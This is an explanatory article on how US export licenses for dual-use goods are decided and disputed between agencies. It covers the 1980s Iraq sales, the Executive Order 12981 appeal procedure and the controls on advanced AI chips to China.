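# Export licensing when agencies disagree: delay, obstruction and controls on advanced chips

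## What an export license for dual-use goods is, and who decides on it

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad for a stated use. Governments use licenses to oversee exports of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licenses for these items under the Export Administration Regulations. The Departments of State, Energy and Defense (the last also called the Department of War since 2025) may review an application before BIS acts on it. Each of these reviewing agencies recommends approval or refusal, and they sometimes disagree because their missions differ. Since October 2022, the same system has controlled sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI models.

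### One machine tool and one chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, military affairs or weapons of mass destruction. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also cover purely civilian goods and some purely military ones that do not warrant the stricter rules for arms.

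Whether a dual-use item needs an export license can depend on where it is going. In a smuggling case, the Department of Justice described a Connecticut-built jig grinder, a high-precision grinding machine, that can be exported to European Union countries without a license but needs one for Russia because of its potential use in nuclear proliferation and defense programs. Stanislav Romanyuk, a Ukrainian who ran an Estonian company, conspired with partners in Latvia and Russia to smuggle one to Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists his sentence as 33 months in prison.

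Nvidia's H200 is a processor for data centers. An online shop can use chips of this class to recommend products to its customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, exempts such commercial recommender systems from one of its license requirements. The rule also lists the uses that worry the government: AI models that help to develop more effective weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. Unlike the grinder, the chip can also be used from another country, because companies can rent computing power abroad. Officials therefore learn less from the delivery address about who will use it.

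### Requirement, review policy and decision

When a newspaper reports that Washington has "allowed" a chip, it may be referring to the license requirement, the review policy or a decision on one application. The license requirement determines whether an exporter has to apply, and it depends on the item, destination, recipient and use. The review policy sets how officials judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, and under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption either way. The decision covers only the goods, parties and uses stated in the application.

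In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of the H200 chip to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still need a license. The rule changed only the standard for judging applications, and only for chips below two ceilings, one on computing power (a "total processing performance" of 21,000) and one on memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second). The applicant must also certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the company ships to customers in the United States. The presumption of denial still applies to applications without the certifications, and to applications to ship the same chip to China from a third country or sell it to a Chinese company's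 subsidiary elsewhere.

BIS and the reviewing agencies still had to decide on each application under the rule. But the change in policy could affect trade before any decision, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year for that reason.

An exporter may also need a license because the buyer is on the Entity List. The list names foreign parties that the US government reasonably believes are involved in, or at significant risk of becoming involved in, activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. An interagency committee decides who goes on it. Exporters needed no license to send lower-level technology to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, for example, until Huawei was added to the list in 2019 and SMIC in 2020.

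### The possible outcomes

Federal regulations allow BIS to approve or deny a license application in whole or in part, or to return it without action. Approval often comes with conditions that limit, for example, who may use the goods or what the recipient may do with them.

Conditions on a license let a reluctant agency get some of what it wants without blocking the sale, but they can be removed later. In GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a study by the audit office of Congress, Defense officials pointed to seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions that the agencies had agreed on in settling a dispute. The officials learned of the removals only when looking up precedents for new applications. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven and said that these either repeated assurances the exporter had given or concerned items and uses outside the application. That may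 be a fair account of those five, but it does not explain why BIS did not ask the other agencies first. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation that BIS do so.

*Part 750*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the procedure for denying a license. BIS must send the applicant a notice of intent to deny within five days of the decision, giving the legal basis and, as far as security allows, the specific considerations behind it. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS reverses its decision, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

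The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returns an application without action when crucial information is missing or when the export turns out to need no license. If the exporter resubmits it, it counts as a new application and the clock restarts. Returned applications make licensing statistics easy to misread, because the approval rate depends on whether they are counted, as CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* notes. BIS approved 85% of nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, but the approval rate alone doesn't show how many of the rest it refused. Similarly, for Chinese companies on the Entity List in 2021, BIS (2024) reported approving $222 billion worth of applications and "denying, revoking, or returning without action" more than $337 billion, without separating refusals from returns in the second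 figure.

### What each agency looks for

According to GAO, BIS's mission is to advance national security, foreign policy and economic objectives, partly by promoting American leadership in strategic technology. The reviewing agencies may review any application, but Part 750 assigns each a narrower set of primary concerns. Defense focuses on encryption and on items controlled for national security or regional stability, while Energy focuses on items controlled for nuclear nonproliferation. State has the longest list, which includes missile technology, regional stability, terrorism, crime control and sanctions. Advanced chips are controlled for regional stability, so Defense and State have the clearest claim to a say in those applications.

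Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, from October 2021, describes what each agency considers. Its author, Mi-Yong Kim, chaired the committee, the first body to hear disputed applications, from 2015 to June 2021. According to Kim, Defense officials ask whether the export would strengthen the recipient's military, or help it work with American forces where that is wanted. Energy officials ask what the item could do for a nuclear weapons program. State officials consider relations with the country concerned. Commerce officials consider the economic effects, and typically argue that if a foreign competitor sells an equivalent item and the license is denied, the American company loses the order and the buyer gets the item anyway.

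Kim insists that Commerce does not advocate for industry at the expense of security, and that it joins the other agencies in refusing a license when the harm is clear. In harder cases, where the harm is unclear, Kim concedes that each agency defines "national security" according to its mission, the facts and, to some extent, the political climate. An argument that substitutes are available is hard to rebut by arguing that the sale would strengthen a military, since both can be true of the same sale.

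Kim writes that disagreements between agencies traditionally sent about 1% of applications to the Operating Committee, which would be some 300 a year at the 2025 volume of about 30,500. The figure deserves some caution because Kim was defending the existing procedure, which dates from President Clinton's Executive Order 12981 of 1995, against an amendment in Congress that would have let one agency's view prevail. The figure is also a share of all applications, most of which have nothing to do with China's leading technology companies. In Kim's last two years as chair, the committee received substantially more cases involving the Entity List and military end users, because new rules had created license requirements without making clear what officials should approve.

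### Controls on advanced chips since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has expanded its chip controls in steps, with some reversals. On October 7, 2022, it restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture its own. It tightened both restrictions in October 2023. Since November 17, 2023, the license requirement has also covered companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, including their subsidiaries in other countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS had to confirm on May 31, 2026 that this rule still applied. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors depend on (Holland & Knight, 2024).

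In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a tiered worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It did restrict the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that companies had until then sold to China without a license. But on December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the more powerful H200 to China, and the review policy changed five weeks later.

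The latest rule dates from November 2026. Before it, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere. The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-headquartered companies, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. It also requires a license for chips going to any data center, in any country, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. That equals about 570 chips at the ceiling of the January rule, a small installation by industry standards. The AI Diffusion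 Rule, which had never been enforced, formally ended at the same time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published this rule, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), its own document, attributes the text and the direction to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. Neither is among the agencies that review license applications, so the people who decide what needs a license are not always the people who decide on the applications.

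### What happens while nobody decides

All of the outcomes above require a decision, but often nobody makes one for months. In the meantime, the default rule determines whether the export can go ahead.

When an export needs a license, the exporter cannot ship the goods without one. BIS is supposed to resolve every application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days, not counting certain pauses. If BIS misses that deadline, the application is not automatically approved, so the sale remains blocked. A reviewing agency such as Defense, however, is treated as having no objection if it fails to give a reasoned recommendation within 30 days, which helps the exporter.

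CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* found that 56% of the exporters who answered its survey reported average license reviews longer than 180 days. The sample leans heavily toward semiconductors, so it is weak evidence about exporters in general. While a chipmaker waits for a license, it cannot ship to its customer, just as if BIS had refused. In one respect it is worse off than after a refusal, because it has no notice of reasons to respond to and no final denial to appeal. Whether its application falls under a presumption of denial or case-by-case review makes no difference until officials decide it.

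Trade continues by default when an export does not yet require a license. For years after October 2022, for example, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in a data center outside China, including in parts of Southeast Asia, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Stopping this required a rule to be written, agreed and published. Companies could keep renting in the meantime, so officials who did not want to stop it only had to let the discussion continue.

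The November rule reversed that default. Data centers already serving such companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license, or they "face future export restrictions". After that date, a data center will be at a disadvantage if its application is still undecided, whereas it benefited while the rule itself was undecided.

Delay therefore helps whichever side the default favors, and the same official may have reason to delay a license but hurry a restriction. The effects of delaying a restriction are harder to undo. When BIS takes a year to approve a sale, the chips can still ship if the buyer has not gone elsewhere. But a restriction imposed after a year leaves the buyer with the chips already delivered, and no later rule can undo the computing done with them.

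## Iraq, 1985 to 1990: licenses granted while agencies disagreed

Between 1985 and August 2, 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Commerce Department licensed American companies to sell Iraq computers, electronics, machine tools and helicopters. Some went to missile development sites. Delay would have kept the goods in the United States, but Commerce often decided within weeks, and in many cases did not consult the agency most likely to object.

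### What Commerce approved

GAO's *U.S. Military Items Exported or Transferred to Iraq in the 1980s* (1994) gives the official totals, based on Commerce's data. Commerce approved 771 licenses worth $1.5 billion and rejected 39 applications. It returned another 323, worth $442 million, without action, mostly because information was missing. Commerce approved 95% of the applications it decided, or 68% if the returned applications are included.

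The $1.5 billion greatly overstates what Iraq received. Three licenses for heavy trucks account for more than $1 billion of it, and those trucks were never shipped. The exporters told Commerce that the buyers had withdrawn at the last minute. Aircraft, helicopters and their parts make up another $308 million. Everything else comes to less than $200 million, and about half of that was computers, based on the $96 million figure in *Licensing Mass Destruction*, a June 1991 study by the Wisconsin Project. The Wisconsin Project is a research group whose director, the law professor Gary Milhollin, was a leading critic of these exports. Some licenses were for small sales, such as a $1,900 computer order for Iraq's Scientific Council. But price is a poor guide to military value, and most of the disputed items cost little compared with the trucks.

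### Which applications other agencies saw

The Export Administration Act of 1979 allowed Commerce to control dual-use items on two grounds, national security and foreign policy. National security controls were meant to keep strategic goods from a list of countries, mainly the Soviet bloc, that did not include Iraq. Foreign policy controls covered matters such as terrorism, human rights and the spread of nuclear weapons, but few applied to Iraq after the State Department took it off the list of terrorist-supporting countries in 1982. Controls on missile technology and on chemical and biological weapons came only in the late 1980s. Commerce officials told GAO that they therefore had no legal basis to refuse Iraq items controlled for national security, unless they believed the goods would end up in a country those controls targeted.

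The Wisconsin Project disagreed, arguing that Commerce could have refused every application the Project criticized. Under its own regulations, Commerce was to consider whether the stated use was acceptable, whether the item could help a nuclear or missile program, and whether the buyer's country had such a program. Both positions may be partly right, since these tests concerned nuclear and missile uses, while the officials were speaking of national security controls. According to the Financial Times, a senior Commerce official conceded that an international agreement on missile technology would have barred up to six of the licenses granted from 1985 to 1987. That is a small share of the 771 licenses, but it covers only missile technology and only those years.

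Commerce also had considerable choice about which agencies to consult. It could refer applications under national security controls to Defense and those under foreign policy controls to State. On the applications it received, Defense could advise only on whether the item would be diverted to the Soviet bloc, not on whether it might help Iraq build a missile. Its officials could raise missile concerns only in an interagency group on nuclear exports, which reviewed 24 of the 771 cases. State reviewed 63 applications and recommended approving 58 and refusing five. Commerce followed State's advice every time.

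The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required Commerce to consult the Energy Department on items that could matter for nuclear explosives. The Wisconsin Project listed 20 computer licenses, worth a total of over $5 million, that Commerce had granted without this consultation, and called each a violation. It inferred that the computers were fast enough to fall under the rule from the fact that they needed a license. The list is therefore good evidence that Commerce habitually skipped consultation, but it does not prove that every one of the 20 licenses broke the law.

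Even where a rule called for referral, Commerce decided whether the rule applied. In January 1988 it approved the export of more than $2 million worth of quartz crystals to two Iraqi buyers, who had said they wanted them for a ground radar system. If the crystals could be used in equipment that supports a launch from the ground, they counted as missile technology, and State should have reviewed the sale. Commerce classified them as outside the missile controls and approved both applications in ten days without State seeing them, so State had no chance to dispute the classification.

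### Saad 16

Saad 16 was a large missile research center at Mosul, in northern Iraq. A German company, Gildemeister Projecta, bought equipment for it. In February 1985 the director of the Saad General Establishment, the Iraqi organization behind the center, sent Gildemeister a description of its 78 laboratories. Four were for testing fuel mixtures, and others were for navigation systems and aerodynamic measurements on models. The Wisconsin Project reports that Commerce received this letter with the first license applications. On May 8, 1985, Gildemeister applied to send the establishment a $60,000 computer. Commerce approved the application six weeks later.

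In November 1986 the Defense Department wrote to Commerce that it had intelligence linking Saad 16 to missile development. Commerce granted the Saad establishment eight computer licenses, worth more than half a million dollars in total, seven of them after Defense's letter. In January 1987 it approved $850,000 worth of measuring and testing equipment for a "Research and Development Center", which was another name for Saad 16, according to an Iraqi letter from May 1986. Commerce did not consult the Energy Department about any of these sales, although the goods were on the list for nuclear review.

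Defense had a chance to object to the testing equipment. Its staff apparently did so but did not take the objection to a higher level, and Commerce issued the licenses. If that account is right, the Pentagon shares the responsibility, because its officials had the intelligence and did not pursue the objection. The November 1986 letter gave Commerce a reason to refuse later applications, but Commerce had no formal obligation to follow it.

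Later warnings also had little effect. In January 1989 the German magazine *Stern* published a list of the laboratories, but in June Commerce approved another sale to the center, of tracking equipment worth $3,000. The CIA also called the export agencies to a special meeting on Iraq early that year. The Wisconsin Project reports that Commerce refused to attend, saying its "judgment might be contaminated".

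### An image-processing system, 1985 to 1990

The Pentagon fought harder over a system that International Imaging Systems, a California company, proposed to sell to Iraq in late 1985. *U.S. Firms Sold Advanced Technology to Iraq* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) follows the case through to the system's shipment, mainly by quoting Stephen Bryen, the Defense official who opposed the sale. The company told the government that Iraq would use the equipment for forestry, soil analysis and mapmaking. The buyer was a space and astronomy research center in Mosul, close to the missile site Iraq was then building. Bryen's staff worried that the system could process reconnaissance photographs and help aim missiles.

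Opponents could block the sale either out of fear that the equipment would be passed to the Soviet Union or with evidence that Iraq would not use it as stated. Bryen says that Defense produced definitive evidence of a military use. Customs seized the equipment, and Paul Freedenberg, the Commerce undersecretary for export controls, agreed to rescind the license over the State Department's objection. Freedenberg later could not recall the incident, so Bryen is the only source for this part of the story.

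The company kept trying. According to an unnamed government official, it eventually got its license, and it shipped the equipment in February 1990, six months before the invasion of Kuwait. Bryen, who had left the Pentagon in 1988, had delayed the sale by about four years, but his success did not bind anyone who handled a later application, and the company needed only one approval that lasted until the goods had shipped.

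### The altered list

In 1990 Doug Barnard, a Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee, asked Commerce for a list of its Iraq licenses. After an anonymous caller said that officials had removed information from it, Barnard asked Commerce's inspector general to investigate. The inspector general found alterations on 68 of the 771 licenses, as the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Probes Records of High-Tech Sales to Iraq* (1992) reports from a copy of the findings. Someone had also altered the department's permanent files.

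The trucks were the most serious example. The original entries described them as "vehicles designed for military use", but the list sent to Congress described them as "commercial utility cargo trucks" or simply "vehicles". An export official told the investigators that the change made clear that the bureau did not license military trucks, and cited a 1983 State Department letter in support. The inspector general called the change "unjustified and misleading". Iraq never received the trucks, so the change mainly hid what Commerce had been willing to approve.

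Another change concerned goods that Iraq did receive. On November 1, 1989, Commerce licensed Hewlett-Packard to sell about $140,000 worth of frequency synthesizers for testing surveillance radar at an Iraqi electronics factory. A sentence in the license file warning that the user was "involved in military matters" was missing from the version sent to Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraqi Arms Sales Files Were Altered* (1992) describes all 68 changes as deletions of military designations, but the newspaper's earlier article also mentions "other changes", so fewer than 68 may have been deletions.

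Dennis Kloske, Freedenberg's successor, acknowledged in June 1992 that he had approved the removals. He said that the removals made the list more accurate and that nobody had meant to deceive Congress. In a February 1991 memo, he had written that the list reflected White House guidance not to volunteer information beyond what Barnard had requested. The inspector general's staff interviewed nobody at the White House. In April 1993, the Justice Department declined to prosecute and gave no reason. A source close to the case told the Los Angeles Times that the FBI had found no criminal intent (*No Prosecutions Seen in Iraq Export Case*, 1993).

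### How much was policy

Presidents Reagan and Bush both wanted trade with Iraq and opposed attempts in Congress to impose sanctions. In 1989 the Bush administration issued a National Security Council directive that called for better relations with Baghdad and endorsed American business there, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *State Department Ignored Warnings of Military Buildup*. When the administration released the license list in March 1991, an official told reporters that the sales were legal and "a reflection of this nation's foreign policy" (Los Angeles Times (1991)).

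State's record supports this. It favored 58 of the 63 sales it reviewed, and it opposed canceling the license for the imaging system. Commerce chose which cases to send, so the 63 may not be typical, but they give little reason to think State would have stopped many of the others. Commerce also wasn't always the agency pressing for the sale. Kloske told Congress in April 1991 that the administration had rejected a proposal a year earlier to restrict high-technology exports to Iraq, and he blamed the State Department. By then State and Defense officials had been blaming Commerce for weeks, as the Los Angeles Times' *White House Denies Commerce Dept. Aide Was Fired* recounts, so each side had a motive for its version.

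But the policy did not extend to arms. From 1980 the State Department refused to license them for Iraq, except to protect its head of state, because the United States was not supposed to help either side in the war with Iran. Supplying equipment for a missile program is hard to reconcile with that restriction. Yet in early 1988 Commerce approved the sale of $1.4 million worth of machine tools and lasers to the Nassr State Enterprise, a buyer for Iraq's Scud missile program. The applications listed the purpose as "general military repair applications such as jet engines, rocketcases, etc." Energy reviewed the sales and agreed to them. Commerce did not consult State or Defense, which were better placed to judge whether work on rocket casings went beyond what the White House intended.

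A presidential order halted one shipment to Iraq, of high-temperature furnaces sold by Consarc, a New Jersey company. Iraq said it needed the furnaces to make artificial limbs for war victims, but they could also melt uranium for bomb cores. Defense officials had learned of the sale in July 1990, when the crates were on a dock in Baltimore, according to testimony in the Los Angeles Times' *2 Ex-Officials Assail U.S. Policy on Past Technology Sales to Iraq*. A Commerce official replied that the policy of the time had permitted the sale and that the furnaces were not on the list of prohibited exports.

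Policy probably explains most of the 771 approvals, including many that Defense would have opposed, but it explains the sales to known weapons sites less well. The White House may have wanted to sell Iraq computers without wanting to equip Saad 16, and the procedure did not require anyone to ask it about that distinction.

### What reformers wanted to change

In June 1991 the House Government Operations Committee blamed Commerce's "poor coordination and institutional bias to promote exports" (Los Angeles Times, *Flaws in U.S. Export Policy Helped Iraq, Report Says*, 1991). The committee proposed an independent licensing agency. The Wisconsin Project also wanted to take dual-use licensing away from Commerce, and to open it to public view. Before the invasion, however, the House had passed a bill that would have reduced Defense's influence over some exports.

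Commerce kept responsibility for licensing, and later reform focused on the procedure. Commerce had largely been free to decide which applications to refer to other agencies, so an agency might not learn of an application it would have opposed. Agencies that were consulted had no firm deadline for responding. Commerce approved the radar crystals in ten days, while the imaging system took more than four years to reach Iraq. Officials who objected also had no clear way to appeal. The Defense staff who opposed the testing equipment for Saad 16 would have had to persuade their own superiors to take up the case, while Commerce remained free to issue the license. Executive Order 12981 addressed all three problems in 1995.

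The order did less to control what happened after a sale. In the mid-1980s a European company sold Iraq kits for arming helicopters. Iraq had bought the helicopters from the United States on a promise of civilian use, and GAO could not establish whether Iraq ever fitted weapons to them. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 1994 review of licenses for nuclear-related goods, found that officials had poor criteria for choosing which buyers to inspect and used ineffective methods to inspect them.

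## Executive Order 12981: the procedure for settling disputes between agencies

The Export Administration Act of 1979, under which Commerce had licensed the Iraq sales, expired in August 1994. President Clinton used emergency powers to set new rules for handling license applications in *Executive Order 12981*, which he signed on December 5, 1995. Under the order, State, Defense and Energy can review every application except the types they have told Commerce they do not want to see. If the agencies disagree, the application goes to a committee, and a department that loses there can appeal, ultimately to the president. Part 750 of the Export Administration Regulations follows the order closely and covers every application registered since February 4, 1996.

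Agencies had deadlines before Executive Order 12981, though the Iraq cases might suggest otherwise. Under the 1979 Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix* (2000), an agency had 20 days to respond to an application that Commerce referred to it, and could ask for 20 more. An agency that didn't respond was treated as having no objection. But Congress also wanted Commerce to decide without referral "to the maximum extent possible", so in many cases the deadlines didn't apply. Part 750 still uses that phrase, although the agencies can now insist on seeing an application.

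### Ninety days in eight steps

The deadlines for the individual steps add up to the 90 calendar days that BIS has for an application, counted from registration. The last column of the table gives the final day of each step for a hypothetical application that BIS registers on March 2, 2026.

| Step | Days allowed | Running total | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 | March 11 |
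| Reviewing agencies send recommendations | 30 | 39 | April 10 |
| Operating Committee chair decides | 14 | 53 | April 24 |
| An agency appeals | 5 | 58 | April 29 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 | May 10 |
| An agency appeals | 5 | 74 | May 15 |
| Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 | May 26 |
| A department appeals to the president | 5 | 90 | May 31 |

In the first nine days, BIS checks whether the exporter has classified the item correctly, asks for anything missing, and returns the application if the export needs no license. Commerce still largely decides the classification, as it did when it placed Iraq's quartz crystals outside the missile controls. Since 2018, Title 50 of the U.S. Code has required Commerce to consult the other departments about classifying an item if they and Commerce "mutually determine" that it is significant enough, so Defense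 cannot force a consultation alone.

A reviewing agency then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If it recommends denial, it must give reasons and cite the statute and the regulation it relies on. An agency that does not respond in time, or objects without reasons and citations, counts as having no objection, but BIS may still refuse the license and another agency may still object.

If all the agencies agree by the 39th day, BIS has no separate deadline for issuing the license, only the overall limit of 90 days.

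### Who decides, and who may appeal

The secretary of commerce appoints a civil servant from the Commerce Department to chair the Operating Committee. Representatives of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy sit on the committee and make recommendations, and officials from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies may attend without a vote. The applicant may present information in person at an open session, after which the chair alone makes the decision.

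In the Bass, Berry & Sims article, former chair Mi-Yong Kim compares the role to that of a neutral judge who applies existing rules to agreed facts. By Kim's own account, most of the chair's decisions in recent years followed unanimous recommendations, and the chair overruled Defense only where the facts or the regulations did not support a denial. The order gives the chair no fixed term or other protection from the secretary who appoints the chair, so the chair's neutrality depends on custom.

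An agency that disagrees has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. The appeal must be in writing, cite the statute and the regulation, and come from a Senate-confirmed official or someone properly acting in such a post. If the order had been in force in the 1980s, Defense staff's objection to the testing equipment for Saad 16 would by itself have sent the case to the Operating Committee. If they had lost there, they would have needed a senior official to sign an appeal within five days.

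Commerce chairs the Advisory Committee, which consists of assistant secretaries or their deputies and decides by majority vote. According to Kim, the Operating Committee chair's decision stands if the vote is tied. Ties became more likely when *Executive Order 13117* (1999) ended the separate vote of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was merging into the State Department, and left four voters. If Commerce supports the chair's decision, Defense now needs both State and Energy to overturn it. Before 1999, it needed any two of State, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

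The head of a department that disagrees with the Advisory Committee's decision can appeal by letter to the Export Administration Review Board, where the secretaries of commerce, state, defense and energy vote. The head of a department that loses there can then appeal in writing to the president. Each appeal requires a more senior person to take up the case, which discourages departments from appealing over small sales. Exporters can contest a final denial but have no part in these appeals.

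### Disputes that the Operating Committee settles by vote

For a few technologies, the Operating Committee can decide by majority vote. Clinton introduced this exception in October 1996 for commercial communications satellites and for "hot-section" technology, which is used in the hottest parts of jet engines. Both were moving from the State Department's arms list to Commerce's list. *Executive Order 13020* (1996) gives no reason for the change, but a vote gave State and Defense more influence over these exports. *Executive Order 13026* (1996) brought the Justice Department into the review of some encryption products that made the same move.

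In 2018 Congress wrote the exception into law and added "emerging or foundational technology" to it. Under the U.S. Code, such matters "may be decided by majority vote", which permits a vote without requiring one. The text of Part 750 in force in March 2026 provides only for the chair to decide at this level.

Advanced chips count as emerging technology only if BIS has formally identified them as such under section 1758 of the 2018 act. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* counts 46 technologies identified this way up to September 2023. BIS controlled 45 of them together with other countries, and the one purely American control had expired. The chip controls of October 2022 were also purely American but had not expired, so they were apparently not among the 46, although BIS drew on the same research in writing them. Disputes over chips therefore seem to have gone to the chair.

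Whether the chair decides or the committee votes mainly determines who has to appeal, because three agencies that oppose the chair can win on appeal anyway. When the chair approves a sale over three objections, one of the objecting agencies must find a Senate-confirmed official to sign an appeal within five days. If the committee decided by vote, Commerce would have to do this instead.

### One application through every level

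Suppose the application of March 2, 2026 is from an American company that wants to sell precision measuring instruments to a Chinese electronics manufacturer. BIS refers it to the agencies on March 11. State and Energy recommend approval. On April 10, the last possible day, Defense recommends denial because the buyer also supplies the Chinese navy, and it cites the statute and the regulation.

The case goes to the Operating Committee. On April 24 the chair approves the sale on condition that the instruments stay at one named factory. An assistant secretary of defense appeals on April 29. The Advisory Committee votes three to one for approval on May 10. The secretary of defense writes to the secretary of commerce on May 15, and the Review Board also votes three to one for approval on May 26. On May 31, the 90th day, the secretary of defense writes to the president.

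Defense has lost every vote, but the instruments are still in the United States. A decision becomes final only if nobody appeals in time, so each appeal kept the license from taking effect. The dispute has so far delayed the exporter by 51 days, counted from the day the agencies could have agreed. The delay may grow much longer, since the order sets no deadline for the president.

If the chair had refused the license, State could have appealed in the same way, but the instruments would not have shipped unless it won. A department that opposes a sale can delay it for a time by appealing, even if it loses.

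### What stops the clock

An application can take far longer than 90 days without anyone missing a deadline, because some delays do not count toward the limit. The most open-ended is the time the applicant takes to respond when BIS or a reviewing agency asks for more information. An agency has ten days after receiving an application to list what is missing. The order lets it ask again, any number of times, if the answers or other new information raise further questions.

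The clock also stops when the applicant agrees to a delay. Under Part 750, the Bureau of Industry and Security may ask a company to accept conditions. After a notice of intent to deny, it may stop the clock while the company renegotiates the sale with its foreign customer. The company has little reason to insist on the deadline, since doing so would probably lead to a refusal.

Other pauses depend on other governments. BIS may check a buyer's identity and reliability before it decides, or the State Department may ask the buyer's government for an assurance about how the buyer will use the goods. The pause applies only if officials start these inquiries on time. For example, BIS must request a check within five days of finding it necessary, and State must approach the foreign government within ten days of receiving a request for an assurance. The foreign government has no deadline for answering.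 Consultations required by an international agreement also stop the clock.

Part 750 adds pauses that were not in the order. They cover security plans for satellite launches and notices to Congress, including a 30-day wait for sensitive goods going to military, police or intelligence users in Iran, North Korea or Syria.

Checks on buyers probably explain few of the long waits. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, BIS completed 54 pre-license checks that fiscal year and processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025. Questions to applicants are a more likely cause, because any agency can ask them about any application.

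### After the ninetieth day

Nothing follows if BIS misses the deadline, and it does not even have to tell the applicant why it is late.

Exporters had more recourse under the 1979 Act. If Commerce delayed a decision in breach of the timetable, it had to tell the applicant in writing within five days. The applicant could petition the secretary of commerce, who had 20 days to correct the problem. The applicant could then ask a federal district court to order compliance. The court could enforce the timetable but could not grant the license. A 1985 provision also required Commerce to send Congress a quarterly list of overdue applications, with the value and destination of each. For applications of "exceptional importance and complexity", the secretary could extend the deadlines to negotiate changes, but had to notify Congress and the applicant.

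Under the Act, when the secretary of defense recommended that the president block a sale to a country under national security controls, the president had 20 days to respond. If the president did not respond in that time, Commerce was to decide without waiting any longer.

The 1995 order contains none of this and expressly creates no right to go to court. When Congress replaced the old Act in 2018, it also exempted export licensing from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies must act. Under that law, a court can normally compel an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed. The old Act contained a similar exemption, and the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, had urged Congress to repeal it. *Recommendation 91-2* (1991) accepted that courts should not burden the conduct of foreign policy,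 but proposed to prevent this by limiting the form of judicial review.

The 2018 law calls for "expeditious" decisions, but its 30-day target appears in the U.S. Code under the heading "Sense of Congress" and only states what Congress would like. In its report for fiscal 2025, BIS calls the 90 days a "statutory benchmark", although the figure comes from the order and the regulation. Congress now receives a yearly description of processing times. An average for completed applications, such as the 62 days BIS reports for 2025, leaves out applications still waiting for a decision.

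### Where an application can wait without a refusal

The application for the measuring instruments could have stalled at almost any point in the spring of 2026. In March, an agency could have sent the company a list of questions, then more questions about the answers. In April, the chair could have taken more than 14 days to decide. Part 750 sets 14 days as the maximum, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) web page *Operating Committee (OC)* says decisions come "on average within 14 days", and many cases can take much longer than the average. In January 2024, Eileen Albanese, a senior BIS official, said that disputes since the chip rules of October 2023 had overwhelmed the committee (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving 'Many' Huawei Applications, Official Says*, 2024).

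The agencies also have to meet, and a disputed case is unlikely to progress if BIS staff do not attend. In Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025), two unnamed sources describe difficulty getting permission from the office of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to attend meetings with other agencies. A BIS spokesperson said that Kessler was "restoring integrity" to the bureau.

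Even after every agency has agreed, BIS still has to issue the license. And a case that reaches the president can wait there indefinitely.

An agency that wants the sale to go ahead can do little before a decision is made, because it can appeal only against a decision. If a licensing matter raises major policy issues, the secretary of commerce must bring it before the Review Board at the request of another cabinet member, but the company cannot make that request. In these cases the Board only makes recommendations to the secretary of commerce, and it has no deadline.

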